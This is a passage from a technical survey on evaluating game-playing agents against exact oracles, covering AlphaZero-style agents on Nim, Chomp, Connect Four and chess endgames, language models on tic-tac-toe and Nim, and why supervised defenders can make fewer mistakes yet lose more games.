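Changing the opponent can also break the principle if moves are graded by the results of play. In a drawn tic-tac-toe position, a move that sets a trap may be the best choice against a careless player but no better than other drawing moves against a perfect one. Grading by game value avoids this, because the optimal moves are defined against perfect replies and so are the same for every opponent. In the attacker-defender game, the two kinds of grading agree whenever the potential starts below 1, because destroying the part with the higher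 potential then guarantees a win, the best possible result, against every attacker.

### Enough information to find it

A policy can be optimal in every training and test task and still be impossible to learn from the training tasks. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure, or look through the windows, which works 95% of the time. Reading the map is optimal in every zoo, but a robot trained in only a few zoos may misread new maps. If it reads 80% of them correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, even though scoring against an oracle would count that choice as a mistake.

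Another experiment tested this with pictures of clothing. The agent guesses what a picture shows, loses a point for each wrong answer, and keeps seeing the same picture until it gets it right. A DQN agent learned the training pictures, but when it got a new one wrong, it kept repeating the same wrong answer. Two modified agents made the same first guess as the DQN, but after an error, one guessed at random and the other tried its next most likely answer. All three performed equally well in training, but both modified agents did better than the DQN on new pictures. A test that graded only the first guess would have given all three agents the same score.

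A test is fair only if the same policy is optimal in both training and testing, and the training contains enough information to determine what that policy does in the test.

Raghu and colleagues applied the second condition when they decided against training defenders on few levels and testing them on more. The optimal rule is the same on every board, so the test would satisfy the principle of unchanged optimality. But they considered it unfair, because the agent can't be expected to learn how much pieces on the extra levels are worth.

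The network has separate inputs for each level of the board. If a defender trains on 10 levels and later plays on 20, the inputs for the extra levels are always zero in training, so the usual learning rule never adjusts the weights attached to them, and those weights keep their random starting values. A person might notice that a piece's weight halves with each step down and continue the pattern, but nothing in training rewards the defender for doing so.

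### Transfer in the attacker-defender game

Raghu and colleagues ran several tests that meet both conditions or come close. In each test, a perfect score was possible from any starting position with a potential below 1.

| Defender trained on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal attacker | Weaker attacker that splits the pieces unevenly | Clear drop |
| Attacker that is also learning | The same weaker attacker | Noticeably better than after training on the optimal attacker |
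| Self-play | Hand-written attacker that is mostly optimal | Better than defenders trained on that attacker |
| Various starting potentials | Potential of 0.99 | Best after training on higher potentials |
| More levels | Fewer levels | Worse as the difference grew |
| Very similar starting positions | A different set of starting positions | Significant drop |

The researchers used three seeds for their basic training experiments and eight for the comparison between the optimal and learning attackers. They reported the transfer results as plots, without tables of exact figures, so the directions of the effects are more reliable than estimates of their sizes.

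The defenders' drop in performance against the weaker attacker is the most surprising result. They started from a potential of 0.95, in games with 5 to 25 levels, and had done well against the optimal attacker. The weaker attacker chooses at random whether to give the smaller part about 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the potential. Destroying the larger part on the first turn therefore lowers the total to between 0.19 and 0.76, which makes the rest of the game much safer. The optimal attacker splits the pieces as evenly as possible, so a correct reply may leave the potential at 0.95.

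Those even splits may explain the poor transfer. If both parts have a potential of 0.475, the defender can destroy either one and still be winning, so it doesn't have to identify the larger one. Against the weaker attacker, destroying the wrong part on the first turn leaves a potential of at least 1.14, which is a lost position. A defender trained mostly on close comparisons may never have learned to make the easy ones reliably.

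The experiments don't test this explanation directly, but other results fit it. The drop led the researchers to test defenders on the most uneven split possible, a single piece against an empty set, where the network sometimes chose wrongly, as described earlier. A lone piece far from the top should also be rare in games against an attacker that keeps the potential high.

Training against a learning attacker would help for the same reason. That attacker often played badly, so it probably produced a wider range of splits, and the defender transferred better to a hand-written strategy that neither had seen. Self-play may have a similar effect, because the attacker's binary search makes the network compare many uneven groups. The defenders it outperformed had trained on the test opponent itself, which should have given them an advantage.

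Variety isn't all that matters. Training on higher potentials, where the defender has less room for error, gave better results at a test potential of 0.99 and at other test potentials. So it also helps if mistakes in training have serious enough consequences for the agent to learn from them.

Poor results on smaller boards are harder to excuse than poor results on larger ones would be. A piece's weight depends only on its distance from the top, and every surviving piece moves up one level per turn. After 15 turns of a 20-level game, all the remaining pieces are on the top levels, so the position is equivalent to one on a five-level board. A defender trained on 20 levels should already be able to play it. Its performance may drop because the positions at the end of its training games differ from those at the start of a short game. The researchers found a similar sensitivity when they trained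 on a single set of very similar starting positions, so they mixed several sets in their main experiments.

Raghu and colleagues also trained some defenders on a small number of levels, then continued training them on a larger number so they could learn the new weights. The earlier training improved their play at lower potentials but interfered with learning at higher ones. Training on an easier version of a task therefore doesn't always prepare an agent well for a harder one, even when the same rule solves both.

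### Outside the training range

Pleiss and colleagues tested agents in states that training doesn't cover, which Raghu and colleagues had chosen not to do. In their synthetic environments, the numbers that describe a state stay between 0 and 1 during training, but the hidden network also gives correct actions outside that range. They compared PPO, SAC and TD3 on 50,000 states in six regions: the training range and five layers around it. The number farthest outside the range is at most 0.1 beyond it in the nearest layer and between 0.4 and 0.5 beyond it in the farthest.

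Across all experiments, with ten seeds each, the average similarity to the correct action fell by 1.38% in the nearest layer and 5.10% in the farthest. The standard deviations were 1.90 and 4.70, so the drop varied a lot between experiments.

A drop of about 5% is more significant than it sounds, because an agent that always answers 0.5 already scores 0.75 in the training range. If a trained agent falls from 0.95 to 0.90, it loses a quarter of its lead over that score. But the constant answer also scores worse outside the range, because the correct actions move toward 0 and 1. For a hidden network with one layer and the default eight state numbers, I roughly calculate that the constant answer would score about 0.64 in the farthest layer. The trained agents' scores fell by less than the constant answer's, so they were still following the correct actions to some extent.

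Once a correct action is close to 0 or 1, it can hardly change any further, and many agents' actions are cut off at the same limits. An agent that has learned which way an action should change may therefore get close to the right answer without knowing the function precisely. Pleiss and colleagues advise caution in the far regions for this reason.

Agents that scored higher in the training range also tended to drop more outside it, with a correlation of 0.66 between the training-range score and the drop to the farthest layer. This is only weak evidence that the better agents had fitted the training range too closely. An agent that has learned little doesn't have a high score to drop from. The drop is also calculated from the training-range score, which pushes the correlation up. It would be about 0.71 if the scores inside and outside the range were unrelated and equally variable. An agent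 with a larger drop can also still do better outside the range. For example, one that falls from 0.95 to 0.88 does better there than one that falls from 0.80 to 0.78.

A more basic objection to the test is that the correct answers outside the range are correct only because the designers continued the same network there. They could have built a second environment that was identical inside the range but had different answers outside it, and an agent could not learn from any amount of training which of the two it was in. In Amidar, an agent that had learned the rules could work out what to do after someone filled in a segment, but here the only rule to apply is the hidden function itself.

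The training data alone don't settle the answer, as the objection says. But Kirk and colleagues point out that all generalization to new conditions requires an assumption about how those conditions relate to the old ones. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption here. The hidden network is so smooth that its exact values throughout the training range would determine its values everywhere else. An agent never has exact values, though, so what matters is how much it can learn from a limited number of examples.

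In another experiment, Pleiss and colleagues trained a network to copy the correct actions directly, using 50,000 steps of perfect play, and tested it inside the training range. It scored 0.998 when the hidden network had one layer and 0.979 when it had ten. With 50 layers it scored 0.803, not far above the 0.75 for a constant answer. The researchers think the amount of data was probably too small. If 50,000 correct answers aren't enough to learn the function inside the range, it makes little sense to treat an agent's errors outside the range as a failure to generalize.

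The test is therefore most useful for simple hidden networks and states just beyond the range. In the other cases, a low score shows that the agent continued the pattern differently from the designers, which isn't necessarily a failure to learn from its training. Giving the network that copied the correct actions the same outer-layer test would be one way to separate the two. If it did no better than the reinforcement learning agents, missing information would be a more likely cause of the drop than the way those agents learned.

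## Agents that win without finding the best moves

An agent that wins from the normal starting position may not find the best move in other positions. Zhou and Riis therefore distinguish champions, which succeed from the start of the game, from experts, which find the best move in every position. They compare a champion to a fighter who is superb on open ground and hopeless in the jungle, but who can always force the fight into the open.

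On the earlier Nim board, with one heap of 2 and N heaps of 1, the first player wins by taking the whole heap of 2 if N is even, or one counter from it if N is odd. Either move leaves only heaps of 1, so later moves can't change the result. An agent that memorizes this one opening move therefore wins every game it starts on that board.

To be an expert, the agent must also know what to do if both players leave the heap of 2 alone for a while. With 57 heaps of 1 left, it has to take one counter from the heap of 2, and with 56 it has to take both. The right move depends on whether the number of heaps of 1 is odd or even (its **parity**). A champion that moves first never has to work this out, because it settles the game on its first turn.

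Parity is hard for neural networks to learn. They usually improve by using partial information, but a network that takes 55 of the 56 heaps into account still does no better than chance.

Self-play makes the problem worse. An AlphaZero-style agent labels the positions in its games by who went on to win, so a late mistake can mislabel all the earlier positions. In earlier experiments, Zhou and Riis found that a modest share of wrong labels could make a network's parity predictions no better than random guessing. Such poor predictions misdirect the search, and the moves it picks become the next training targets.

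### AlphaZero-style agents on Nim

Zhou and Riis trained agents on Nim boards with 5, 6 and 7 heaps. The five-heap board starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. The six-heap board adds a heap of 11, and the seven-heap board adds heaps of 11 and 13. After each round of training, the agent played its earlier versions to get an Elo rating, and the researchers used the nim-sum to check its network.

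| Heaps | Positions | Moves at the start | Simulations per move | Rating | Accuracy of value network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 25 | 50 | Rose quickly | About 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 36 | 60 | Rose more slowly | Just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 49 | 100 | Stalled after about 420 rounds | Near 50% |

A simulation is one pass of the tree search, which follows a line of moves to a new position and evaluates it. Accuracy is the share of positions where the network's estimate had the right sign, positive for a won position and negative for a lost one.

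Zhou and Riis treat 50% as the score for guessing, but most Nim positions are won for the player to move. A count using the nim-sum puts the share at 90% on the five-heap board, 92.5% on the six-heap board and about 94% on the seven-heap board. The researchers tested every position on five heaps, so a network that always answered "won" would have scored 90% there. It should also have scored over 90% on the larger boards, where they tested 10,000 random positions, unless they balanced the samples.

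The 90% accuracy on five heaps is therefore weak evidence that the network could tell won positions from lost ones. It may well have been able to, but we would need its accuracy on each kind separately to know. On seven heaps, the network did much worse than it would have by always answering "won". This is probably because of the training labels. The players alternate, so about half the positions in every self-play game are labelled "won", even though far more than half of all positions really are won.

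The test of move choice is easier to interpret because it compares the network with a random player. With five heaps, the network's top-ranked move was a winning move much more often than a random move was. This advantage shrank with six heaps and nearly disappeared with seven.

Yet the seven-heap agent's rating had risen before it stalled. The rating only compares an agent with its predecessors, which were also weak. Near the end of a game, the search can reach the final move without help from the network, so an agent may gain rating points from its endgame play while still choosing its opening moves almost at random.

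### A winning move the search didn't find

The five-heap game starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the only winning first move is to take the whole heap of 9. The agent's network gave that move a probability of 97.9%.

Suppose the first player instead takes two counters from the heap of 7, leaving 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9. The only winning reply is to take seven counters from the heap of 9. The network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. Zhou and Riis then ran the search for much longer than in training and recorded how much of it went to the winning move:

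| Simulations | Share spent on the winning move | Approximate number of visits |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.56% | 1 |
| 256 | 0.39% | 1 |
| 1,024 | 0.09% | 1 |
| 65,536 | 0.0015% | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 0.00021% | 9 |

The search failed because it rarely tried the winning move. The last column, calculated from the shares, shows that it tried the move once in its first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in four million. The game has only 3,840 positions, so a program that evaluated each one once would solve it with less than a thousandth of the work.

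The network correctly valued its highest-probability move at −0.99, almost a certain loss. But the search explores each move in proportion to the probability the network assigns it, so a move with a tiny probability gets very few visits even when the estimated values of the alternatives are terrible.

Longer searches sometimes help. In a six-heap position with one winning move, the network's four highest-rated moves all lost, but its probabilities were less concentrated, with 47.4% on the top one. The search put 0.29% of its visits on the winning move after 1,024 simulations, 53.7% after 65,536 and 99.1% after four million.

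On seven heaps, the agent couldn't even find a good opening. The nim-sum gives three winning moves: taking 3 from the heap of 9, 7 from the heap of 11, or 11 from the heap of 13. The network spread its probabilities almost evenly over all 49 moves. After four million simulations, the second of these moves had 1.15% of the visits and the third had 0.65%, both less than the 2% an even split would give. (For the heap of 9, the paper tracks taking seven counters, which is a losing move.)

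### The learning method or the network?

These failures could come from the network, from self-play or from the search. Zhou and Riis ran two controls on five heaps to separate the causes.

In the first experiment, they replaced the network with two lookup tables, one for move probabilities and one for values, and kept the rest of the training the same. A table has a separate entry for every position, so parity is no harder for it than any other function. Both tables reached about 80% accuracy over all positions. The move table was about twice as accurate as the network, but the value table was no more accurate than the network.

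This is good evidence that the training method can produce much better move choices on the small board than the network learned. It is weaker evidence about larger boards, because an agent using a table learns nothing about a position until it visits it. That is manageable with 3,840 positions but much slower with 645,120. The control also doesn't explain the errors in the value estimates, because replacing the network didn't improve those estimates.

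The second control used the same network on a different game, in which one player could take counters only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, and the other only from the heaps of 3 and 7. A player with no counters left on their turn loses, so the best plan is to make them last by taking one at a time. The network learned this within ten rounds of training. In a test position with eight counters on each side, it gave 93% of its probability to single-counter moves when it played one side and at least 83% when it played the other.

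The quick success makes a programming error or an unsuitable board encoding less likely. But the new game removes more than parity, because taking one counter is always right and an agent can therefore be an expert without looking at the heap sizes. A better control would be a game whose best move depends on the whole board but not on parity.

The agents' network was also small, with a single recurrent layer of 128 units that read the heaps in order, although order doesn't matter in Nim. Zhou and Riis report that adding layers often made training unstable, but they didn't try networks designed to ignore order. They also used only 50 to 100 simulations per move in training. They say they set out to diagnose the difficulty, not to prove that no AlphaZero-style agent can master Nim.

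Similar errors occur in a much larger network. In a chess position built to imitate a small game of Nim, Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modeled on AlphaZero, gave 50.4% of its probability to a losing move and 20.7% to the winning move, though search corrected the mistake almost at once. In another position, from a real game, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after exploring more than a million positions. These examples show that such errors can remain after extensive training, but two chosen positions aren't enough to estimate how common they are.

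### Giving the network the previous position

In *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis (2024) looks for ways around parity. He first proves that networks with a fixed number of layers, a polynomial number of units, and weights and thresholds from a fixed range can't master Nim on boards of every size. His proof uses the same kind of board as before, with one heap of 2 and the other heaps of 1 or 0. Ordinary networks don't have to obey those restrictions, so the theorem doesn't prove that parity caused the failures in the experiments.

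One remedy is to show the network two boards, the current one and the one before the opponent's last move. The rules of Nim make the earlier board irrelevant to the best move, but it can make the calculation much shorter. Suppose the agent has just left heaps of 3, 5 and 6, which have a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 4:

1. Compare the old and new sizes of the heap that changed: 5 ⊕ 4 = 1.
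2. Find a heap that gets smaller when combined with this number: 3 ⊕ 1 = 2.
3. Reduce the 3 to 2. The heaps are now 2, 4 and 6, and the nim-sum is zero again.

With this shortcut, the agent never has to compute the nim-sum of the whole board, but it works only if the nim-sum was zero before the opponent's move, as it is when the agent has played correctly so far. In the position the five-heap agent failed on, the board had a nim-sum of 9 before the opponent reduced the heap of 7 to 5. The difference is 7 ⊕ 5 = 2, so an agent using the shortcut would reduce the heap of 3 to 1, and the opponent could then win by taking the heap of 9.

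Seeing two boards can therefore help an agent become a champion if it knows the right opening move, but it doesn't make the agent an expert. Riis calls this limited ability "restoration mastery". He tested it on boards with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, giving networks a million examples of correct replies. The network that saw two boards learned to restore the nim-sum, while the one that saw a single board had low accuracy.

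Another of his methods works from any position. If both players in a simulated game take one counter at a time, the winner depends only on whether the total number of counters is odd, so the result gives the last binary digit of the nim-sum. The other digits come from similar games in which the players take 2, 4 or 8 counters whenever they can. Using networks trained to play by these rules, a simple controller correctly classified every test position as won or lost.

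But Riis supplied the rules himself and trained the networks on correct examples. His results show that extra information can remove the need to compute parity in one step. They don't show that an AlphaZero-style agent would discover any of this through self-play, and he doesn't claim that it would.

### Chomp and Connect Four

In July 2026, Kong and colleagues tested AlphaZero-style agents on two other games with exact oracles. Their Chomp agents used networks with nine residual blocks, deeper than the Nim agents' networks, and ran 800 simulations per move. They trained three agents for each board and method, using ten rounds of 700 self-play games. They then graded 60 games that the agents played against themselves, as well as single positions reached by random moves.

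The table covers the plain agents and two modified versions. One saw the last three boards instead of one, following Riis's idea. The other also learned from the oracle's best moves during training.

| Game | Agent | Match rate in games | Flawless games (of 60) | Right moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Plain | 78.5% | 0 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | Oracle labels | 84.9% | 0 | 43 of 56 |
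| Chomp, 9×10 | Plain | 60.9% | 0 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Three boards | 48.3% | 0 | 6 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Oracle labels | 94.8% | 34 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Plain | 47.4% | 0 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Three boards | 46.3% | 0 | 10 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Oracle labels | 100% | 60 | 29 of 35 |

The plain agents weren't champions in any of the three cases. On both Chomp boards, they got the first move wrong in all 60 games, and in Connect Four they made their first mistake, on average, within the first two moves. The Connect Four figures are somewhat harsh because the solver marks slow wins as wrong.

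A match rate of 47% or 61% also overstates the quality of opening play in Chomp. In one example game on the 10×11 board, the first three moves were wrong and the ten graded moves after them were right. By then, fewer squares were left and the search could reach closer to the end of the game.

In example games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, the plain agent found the winning opening and every winning move after it. The 9×10 board is only nine squares larger than 9×9, so its size doesn't explain the failure. Square boards have the simple copying strategy described earlier, but no such shortcut exists for 9×10.

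Kong and colleagues describe the plain agents as strong players, but their evaluation includes no matches against other programs or people. The evaluation is good evidence that the agents were far from perfect, and weaker evidence that they were strong.

Showing the network three boards didn't help, and on the 9×10 board it made the match rate clearly worse. This doesn't contradict Riis. A move in Nim changes one number, so the difference between two boards is simple, but a move in Chomp can remove squares from many rows at once. The shortcut also works only if the agent has left its opponent in a lost position, which these agents usually hadn't done early in the game.

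### Training on the oracle's answers

The third kind of agent was trained with an extra loss term that decreased as the network gave more probability to moves in the optimal move set. The oracle labeled positions from the agent's own self-play games, but the agent had no access to the oracle when choosing moves.

On the 10×11 Chomp board, the labels raised the number of flawless games from none to 60 out of 60. This strongly suggests that the network was large enough to learn good openings and that ordinary self-play hadn't given it the right training targets. The labels helped less in Connect Four, where the average first mistake came about four moves later but the agents still played no flawless games.

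The 60 flawless games tested only the first player, which made all 793 graded moves. It always kept its win, so the second player never had a winning position. On random positions, which could include boards that the agent's own play would avoid, the agent found a winning move in 29 of 35 (82.9%), so it was not an expert, though it was at least close to being a champion.

With only 35 positions, the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 67% to 92%. The other samples are just as limited:

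| Agent with oracle labels | Right moves | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 | 34 of 34 | 90% to 100% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 29 of 35 | 67% to 92% |
| Connect Four | 43 of 56 | 64% to 86% |

These Wilson intervals treat the positions as independent and leave out most of the uncertainty from training only three agents. They also help explain why the agents found a winning move in all 34 random positions on the 9×10 board but played only 34 of 60 games without a mistake. An agent that finds a winning move 95% of the time would do so in all 34 positions about one time in six. In Connect Four, the plain agents' interval runs from 46% to 71%, so the improvement on random positions is only modest evidence by itself. The much larger set of moves from complete games also shows an improvement.

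Using the oracle in training also changes what the match rate measures. The plain agent could find optimal moves only by playing and searching, so a high match rate would mean that self-play had led it to good decisions. A perfect score by the labeled agent in Chomp may partly reflect memorization, because its test games started from the same full board as its 7,000 training games and probably reached many positions that the oracle had labeled in training.

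The random positions are a better test, but some of them may have appeared in training too. A cleaner experiment would keep a set of positions out of the labeled data and report results on those. Kong and colleagues also didn't train a network on the labels alone, so we can't tell how much the self-play contributed.

The labels corrected the network's choice of moves but not its value targets, which still came from the results of games. In the labeled agents' test games on the 9×10 board, there were 1,065 positions where the player to move would have lost against perfect play, but that player went on to win from 149 of them. Training on such results would teach the network that those positions were good. The method also needs an oracle, so it can't improve an agent in a game where nobody knows the best moves.

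### Leela Chess Zero in the endgame

In a much larger test, *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) compared Leela's moves with tablebases in three-piece chess endings and six kinds of four-piece ending. It included only positions where a player could spoil a win or a draw, and counted a move as a mistake only if it worsened the result.

They tested an early network, trained for just 60 updates, and a strong one from the same series. Adding up their results for the 20.6 million four-piece positions gives these totals:

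| | Mistakes by the network alone | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early network | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| Strong network | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

With search, the strong network made about one mistake in 29,000 positions, and none in the three-piece endings. So an AlphaZero-style agent can come very close to expert play over a complete set of positions, including many that its own games would never reach. Training and search each removed more than 90% of the mistakes.

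This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that self-play only teaches agents to handle familiar openings. Chess endings have patterns that a network can use, and Leela had far more training than the Nim and Chomp agents. But positions with so few pieces are the easiest part of chess for search to solve.

The network alone made more mistakes where it had fewer similar positions to learn from. Haque and colleagues grouped the positions by the number of moves to the decisive checkmate and found more errors at distances with fewer positions. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) reports a similar pattern with a different version of Leela. In endings with a queen against a rook, where about 5% of the paper's positions were draws, the network alone spoiled 4.6% of the draws but 0.8% of the wins.

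They also tested Stockfish, another leading program, without its search, and extended the comparison to a 1% sample of some five-piece endings. Stockfish's network made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela's. They set both programs to a rating of 2850, the highest setting Stockfish offered, so both may make fewer mistakes at full strength.

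Testing an agent only with search can hide weaknesses in its network. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, a 2023 study of AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, the agent quickly learned to play well with search, but its results dropped considerably when it chose moves from the network alone.

Search occasionally replaces a correct move with a worse one. In one position that Haque and colleagues examined, Leela's network ranked a winning pawn move highest. With up to 1,600 simulations, the program instead chose a king move that only draws, because the network slightly overrated the resulting position. Leela returned to the pawn move for good after about 2,700 simulations, when the search was deep enough to confirm the win.

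Preserving a win on each move doesn't guarantee that the agent ever delivers checkmate, and Haque and colleagues leave that question for later work. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) tests this on a different kind of agent, a network built from chess heuristics instead of trained, which had to win with a king and rook against a lone king.

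Against one optimal defender, the network forced checkmate from 61.79% of the 175,168 positions. When tested against every possible defense, it did so from only 8.66%. An optimal defender holds out as long as possible against perfect play, but another defender may reach positions that the network handles badly. An agent that beats a perfect opponent is therefore not necessarily a champion, because a champion has to succeed against all opponents.

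### Language models on solved games

Researchers have also begun to grade language models move by move. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, had nine models play tic-tac-toe and Nim against a perfect opponent. Each model played each game 100 times, moving first in half. The researchers left out positions where every move was optimal, which avoids the inflated scores described earlier.

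They also disguised tic-tac-toe as a game with numbers. Players take turns claiming numbers from 6 to 14, and the first to hold three that add up to 30 wins. These numbers fit into a 3×3 grid in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 30, so the best moves are the same as in the original game. The match rates for the six smaller models were:

| Model | Tic-tac-toe | Number version | Nim |
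|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% | 95.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 77.9% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% |

Two models got clearly worse in the number version, but none of the others did, and three had higher match rates. If the models had only been recalling familiar tic-tac-toe boards, disguising the game should have made all of them worse. This result doesn't rule out recall completely, because a model can recognize the hidden game and then recall how to play it. Tic-tac-toe appeared by name in 42% of GPT-5 nano's reasoning summaries for the number version.

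The three strongest models played Nim perfectly against the perfect opponent and tic-tac-toe almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro drew all 100 games of tic-tac-toe, GPT-5.4 drew 96 and GLM-5.2 drew 91.

The Nim scores come from a narrow set of positions. The games began with heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7, a losing position for the player who moves first. When the model moved first, the perfect opponent kept it in losing positions, so none of its moves counted. The published confidence intervals imply only about 150 graded moves per model, all from games in which the model moved second and so began in a winning position.

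An agent that does better against a perfect opponent may do worse against a weaker one. GPT-5 mini won 49 of its 50 winnable games against the perfect opponent, and GPT-5 nano won 44. But against an opponent that moved at random, GPT-5 nano won 96 of 100 games and GPT-5 mini won 88. A random opponent reaches positions that a perfect one avoids, and GPT-5 mini may have played those positions less well. The match rates against the random opponent would show whether it did, since the difference in wins is small enough that chance could explain much of it.

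In Connect Four, Rada and Lisý tested only the three strongest models, which now have more capable successors. Each lost all ten games against a tree-search program using 5,000 simulations per move. The models made about ten moves per game on average, so their serious mistakes probably came early. But the researchers recorded only the games' results and lengths, because they considered exact optimality hard to compute.

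Pons's solver is fast enough that it could have identified the mistakes. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) has language models play ten games against the solver, which also scores each of their moves. Grading the 2026 games this way would show whether the models lost through one early blunder or a series of smaller errors.

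## Why fewer mistakes can mean worse play

An agent that finds the right move more often usually wins more often. Raghu and colleagues found an exception when they compared two ways of training a defender for the attacker-defender game.

They first trained a defender by reinforcement learning and saved every position it encountered. They then trained a second network with the same architecture by supervised learning, giving it the correct move for each saved position, which was to destroy the part with the higher potential (the weighted count of pieces described earlier). Both networks therefore learned from the same positions, but the first received only the result of each game, while the second received the correct move for every position.

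As expected, the supervised defender chose the formula's move more often. But the reinforcement learner won more games, and its lead widened as the number of levels, K, increased. The supervised defender's share of correct moves stayed high even as its results got worse.

### Harmless and fatal mistakes

This is possible because the formula's move is often not the only one that wins. The table shows two mistakes on a board with K = 3, where each piece on level 0 has a weight of 1/8.

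| Pieces on level 0 | Potential | Attacker's split | Potential after the formula's move | Potential after the other move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 3/8 | Two and one | 1/4 | 1/2, still won |
| Seven | 7/8 | Five and two | 1/2 | 5/4, lost |

With three pieces, the correct choice by the formula is to destroy the two and keep the one. A defender that keeps the two makes a mistake, but the potential is still below 1, so the defender can still force a win. With seven pieces, keeping the five puts five pieces on level 1. The attacker can split them into three and two, so at least two pieces reach level 2 whichever part the defender destroys. The attacker then puts at least one of those pieces in each part, so one reaches the top whatever the defender does.

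A part with a potential of at least 1/2 is too dangerous to keep. Raghu and colleagues call it a **terminal mistake** when only one part is that dangerous and the defender keeps it. A **fatal mistake** is a terminal mistake in a position the defender was winning before the attacker's split, like the one with seven pieces. If the attacker splits eight pieces into six and two, keeping the six is terminal but not fatal, because the defender was losing until the attacker's poor split gave it a chance to win.

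A defender that starts with a potential below 1 can't lose without making a fatal mistake. Suppose two defenders each play 100 games of ten turns from won positions, against an attacker that never lets them recover from a fatal mistake. The first makes 150 wrong moves, five of them fatal, and the second makes 50, of which 30 are fatal. The first defender wins 95 games with 85% of its moves correct, while the second wins 70 with 95% correct.

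Raghu and colleagues found the same kind of difference between their two defenders. The supervised defender made many more fatal mistakes, and they attribute its collapse in performance to those mistakes.

Their count of correct moves is also stricter than the oracle-match rate defined earlier. They counted a move as correct only if it matched the formula's choice, so keeping two pieces out of three was an error even though that move is optimal. Some of the reinforcement learner's extra "mistakes" were probably optimal moves, and a match rate that accepted every winning move might have put the learner ahead. One-step regret would be 0 for the harmless mistake in the table and 2 for the fatal one.

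A harmless mistake can still matter if the agent makes another one later. In the three-piece position, the formula's move leaves one piece on level 1, and the defender could wrongly spare it on the next turn and still win. The harmless mistake leaves two pieces on level 1, and if the defender then spares both, the potential rises to 1 and the game is lost. The first mistake still has a regret of zero, because regret is calculated assuming perfect play afterwards.

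### When the mistakes happened

The researchers also plotted the share of correct moves by the number of moves left in the game. The reinforcement learner was more accurate over the last couple of moves, the supervised defender was more accurate for roughly a third of the game before that, and the reinforcement learner was more accurate over most of the earlier moves. The supervised defender could still be more accurate overall because the total includes more moves from near the end, since only long games have a move that is fifteen from the end.

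The result for the last move is weaker evidence than it looks. A defender wins by emptying the board, so its last move in a won game must destroy the part that contains all the remaining pieces, which is always the correct move according to the formula. A defender that wins more games will therefore tend to score better on last moves, even if it has no special skill at endings.

The advantage on earlier moves doesn't have this problem. Raghu and colleagues suggest that the supervised defender did best where the potentials were easier to tell apart.

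### Learning which moves matter

They conjecture that reinforcement learning concentrates on the moves that matter for winning. Ordinary supervised training penalizes confusing two harmless moves as much as confusing a winning move with a losing one. A reinforcement learner gets a different reward only if its choice changes the result, so if it wins after either move, it has no incentive to prefer the formula's move.

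The trade-off arises because these networks still made errors, and the training method affected which moves they got wrong. A large enough network with enough training could get both kinds of move right. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) describes an extreme case in which a car learns to drive near a cliff. Once the car drives off the cliff, the expert's advice is just to go straight, which is easy to copy. A method that only counts agreement with the expert may therefore learn to drive off the cliff. The paper proposes training on the future cost of each action instead of on whether it matches the expert's.

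Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, make a related argument about learning from recorded data. They call a state non-critical if many actions are nearly as good as the best one. For example, a robot can take many routes across a wide room but must take a particular one through a narrow doorway. They prove that, under certain conditions, learning from rewards does at least as well as copying the expert when critical states are rare.

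But in their proof, the two methods do equally well at the critical states. The reward-based learner gains its advantage at the other states, where it can settle quickly on any good action. This supports the idea that rewards let an agent ignore unimportant distinctions. It doesn't imply that the agent will make fewer mistakes at the doorway, which is closer to what happened in the attacker-defender game.

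In their experiments, the benefit also depended on tuning. On three simulated grasping tasks, a tuned reward-based method succeeded in 24%, 50% and 52% of attempts, compared with 15%, 17% and 33% for copying the same expert data. Before tuning, the reward-based method beat copying on only one of the three tasks, by less than three percentage points.

### Drifting into unfamiliar positions

The other explanation is that the supervised defender played well in positions from the reinforcement learner's games, which it was trained on, but reached different positions in its own games. A choice that the reinforcement learner wouldn't have made could lead to positions that were rare or absent in the training data, where the defender could make more mistakes and end up even further from that data.

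According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), a network that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states its expert visits can make up to about $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps when it acts for itself. With an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, that is four mistakes instead of the 0.2 expected if errors didn't compound. In this worst case, the first mistake leads to a mistake at every later step. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents compounding errors as a central difficulty of learning by imitation.

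The remedy Ross and colleagues propose is called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a network on the expert's answers.
2. Let the network act, and record the states it reaches.
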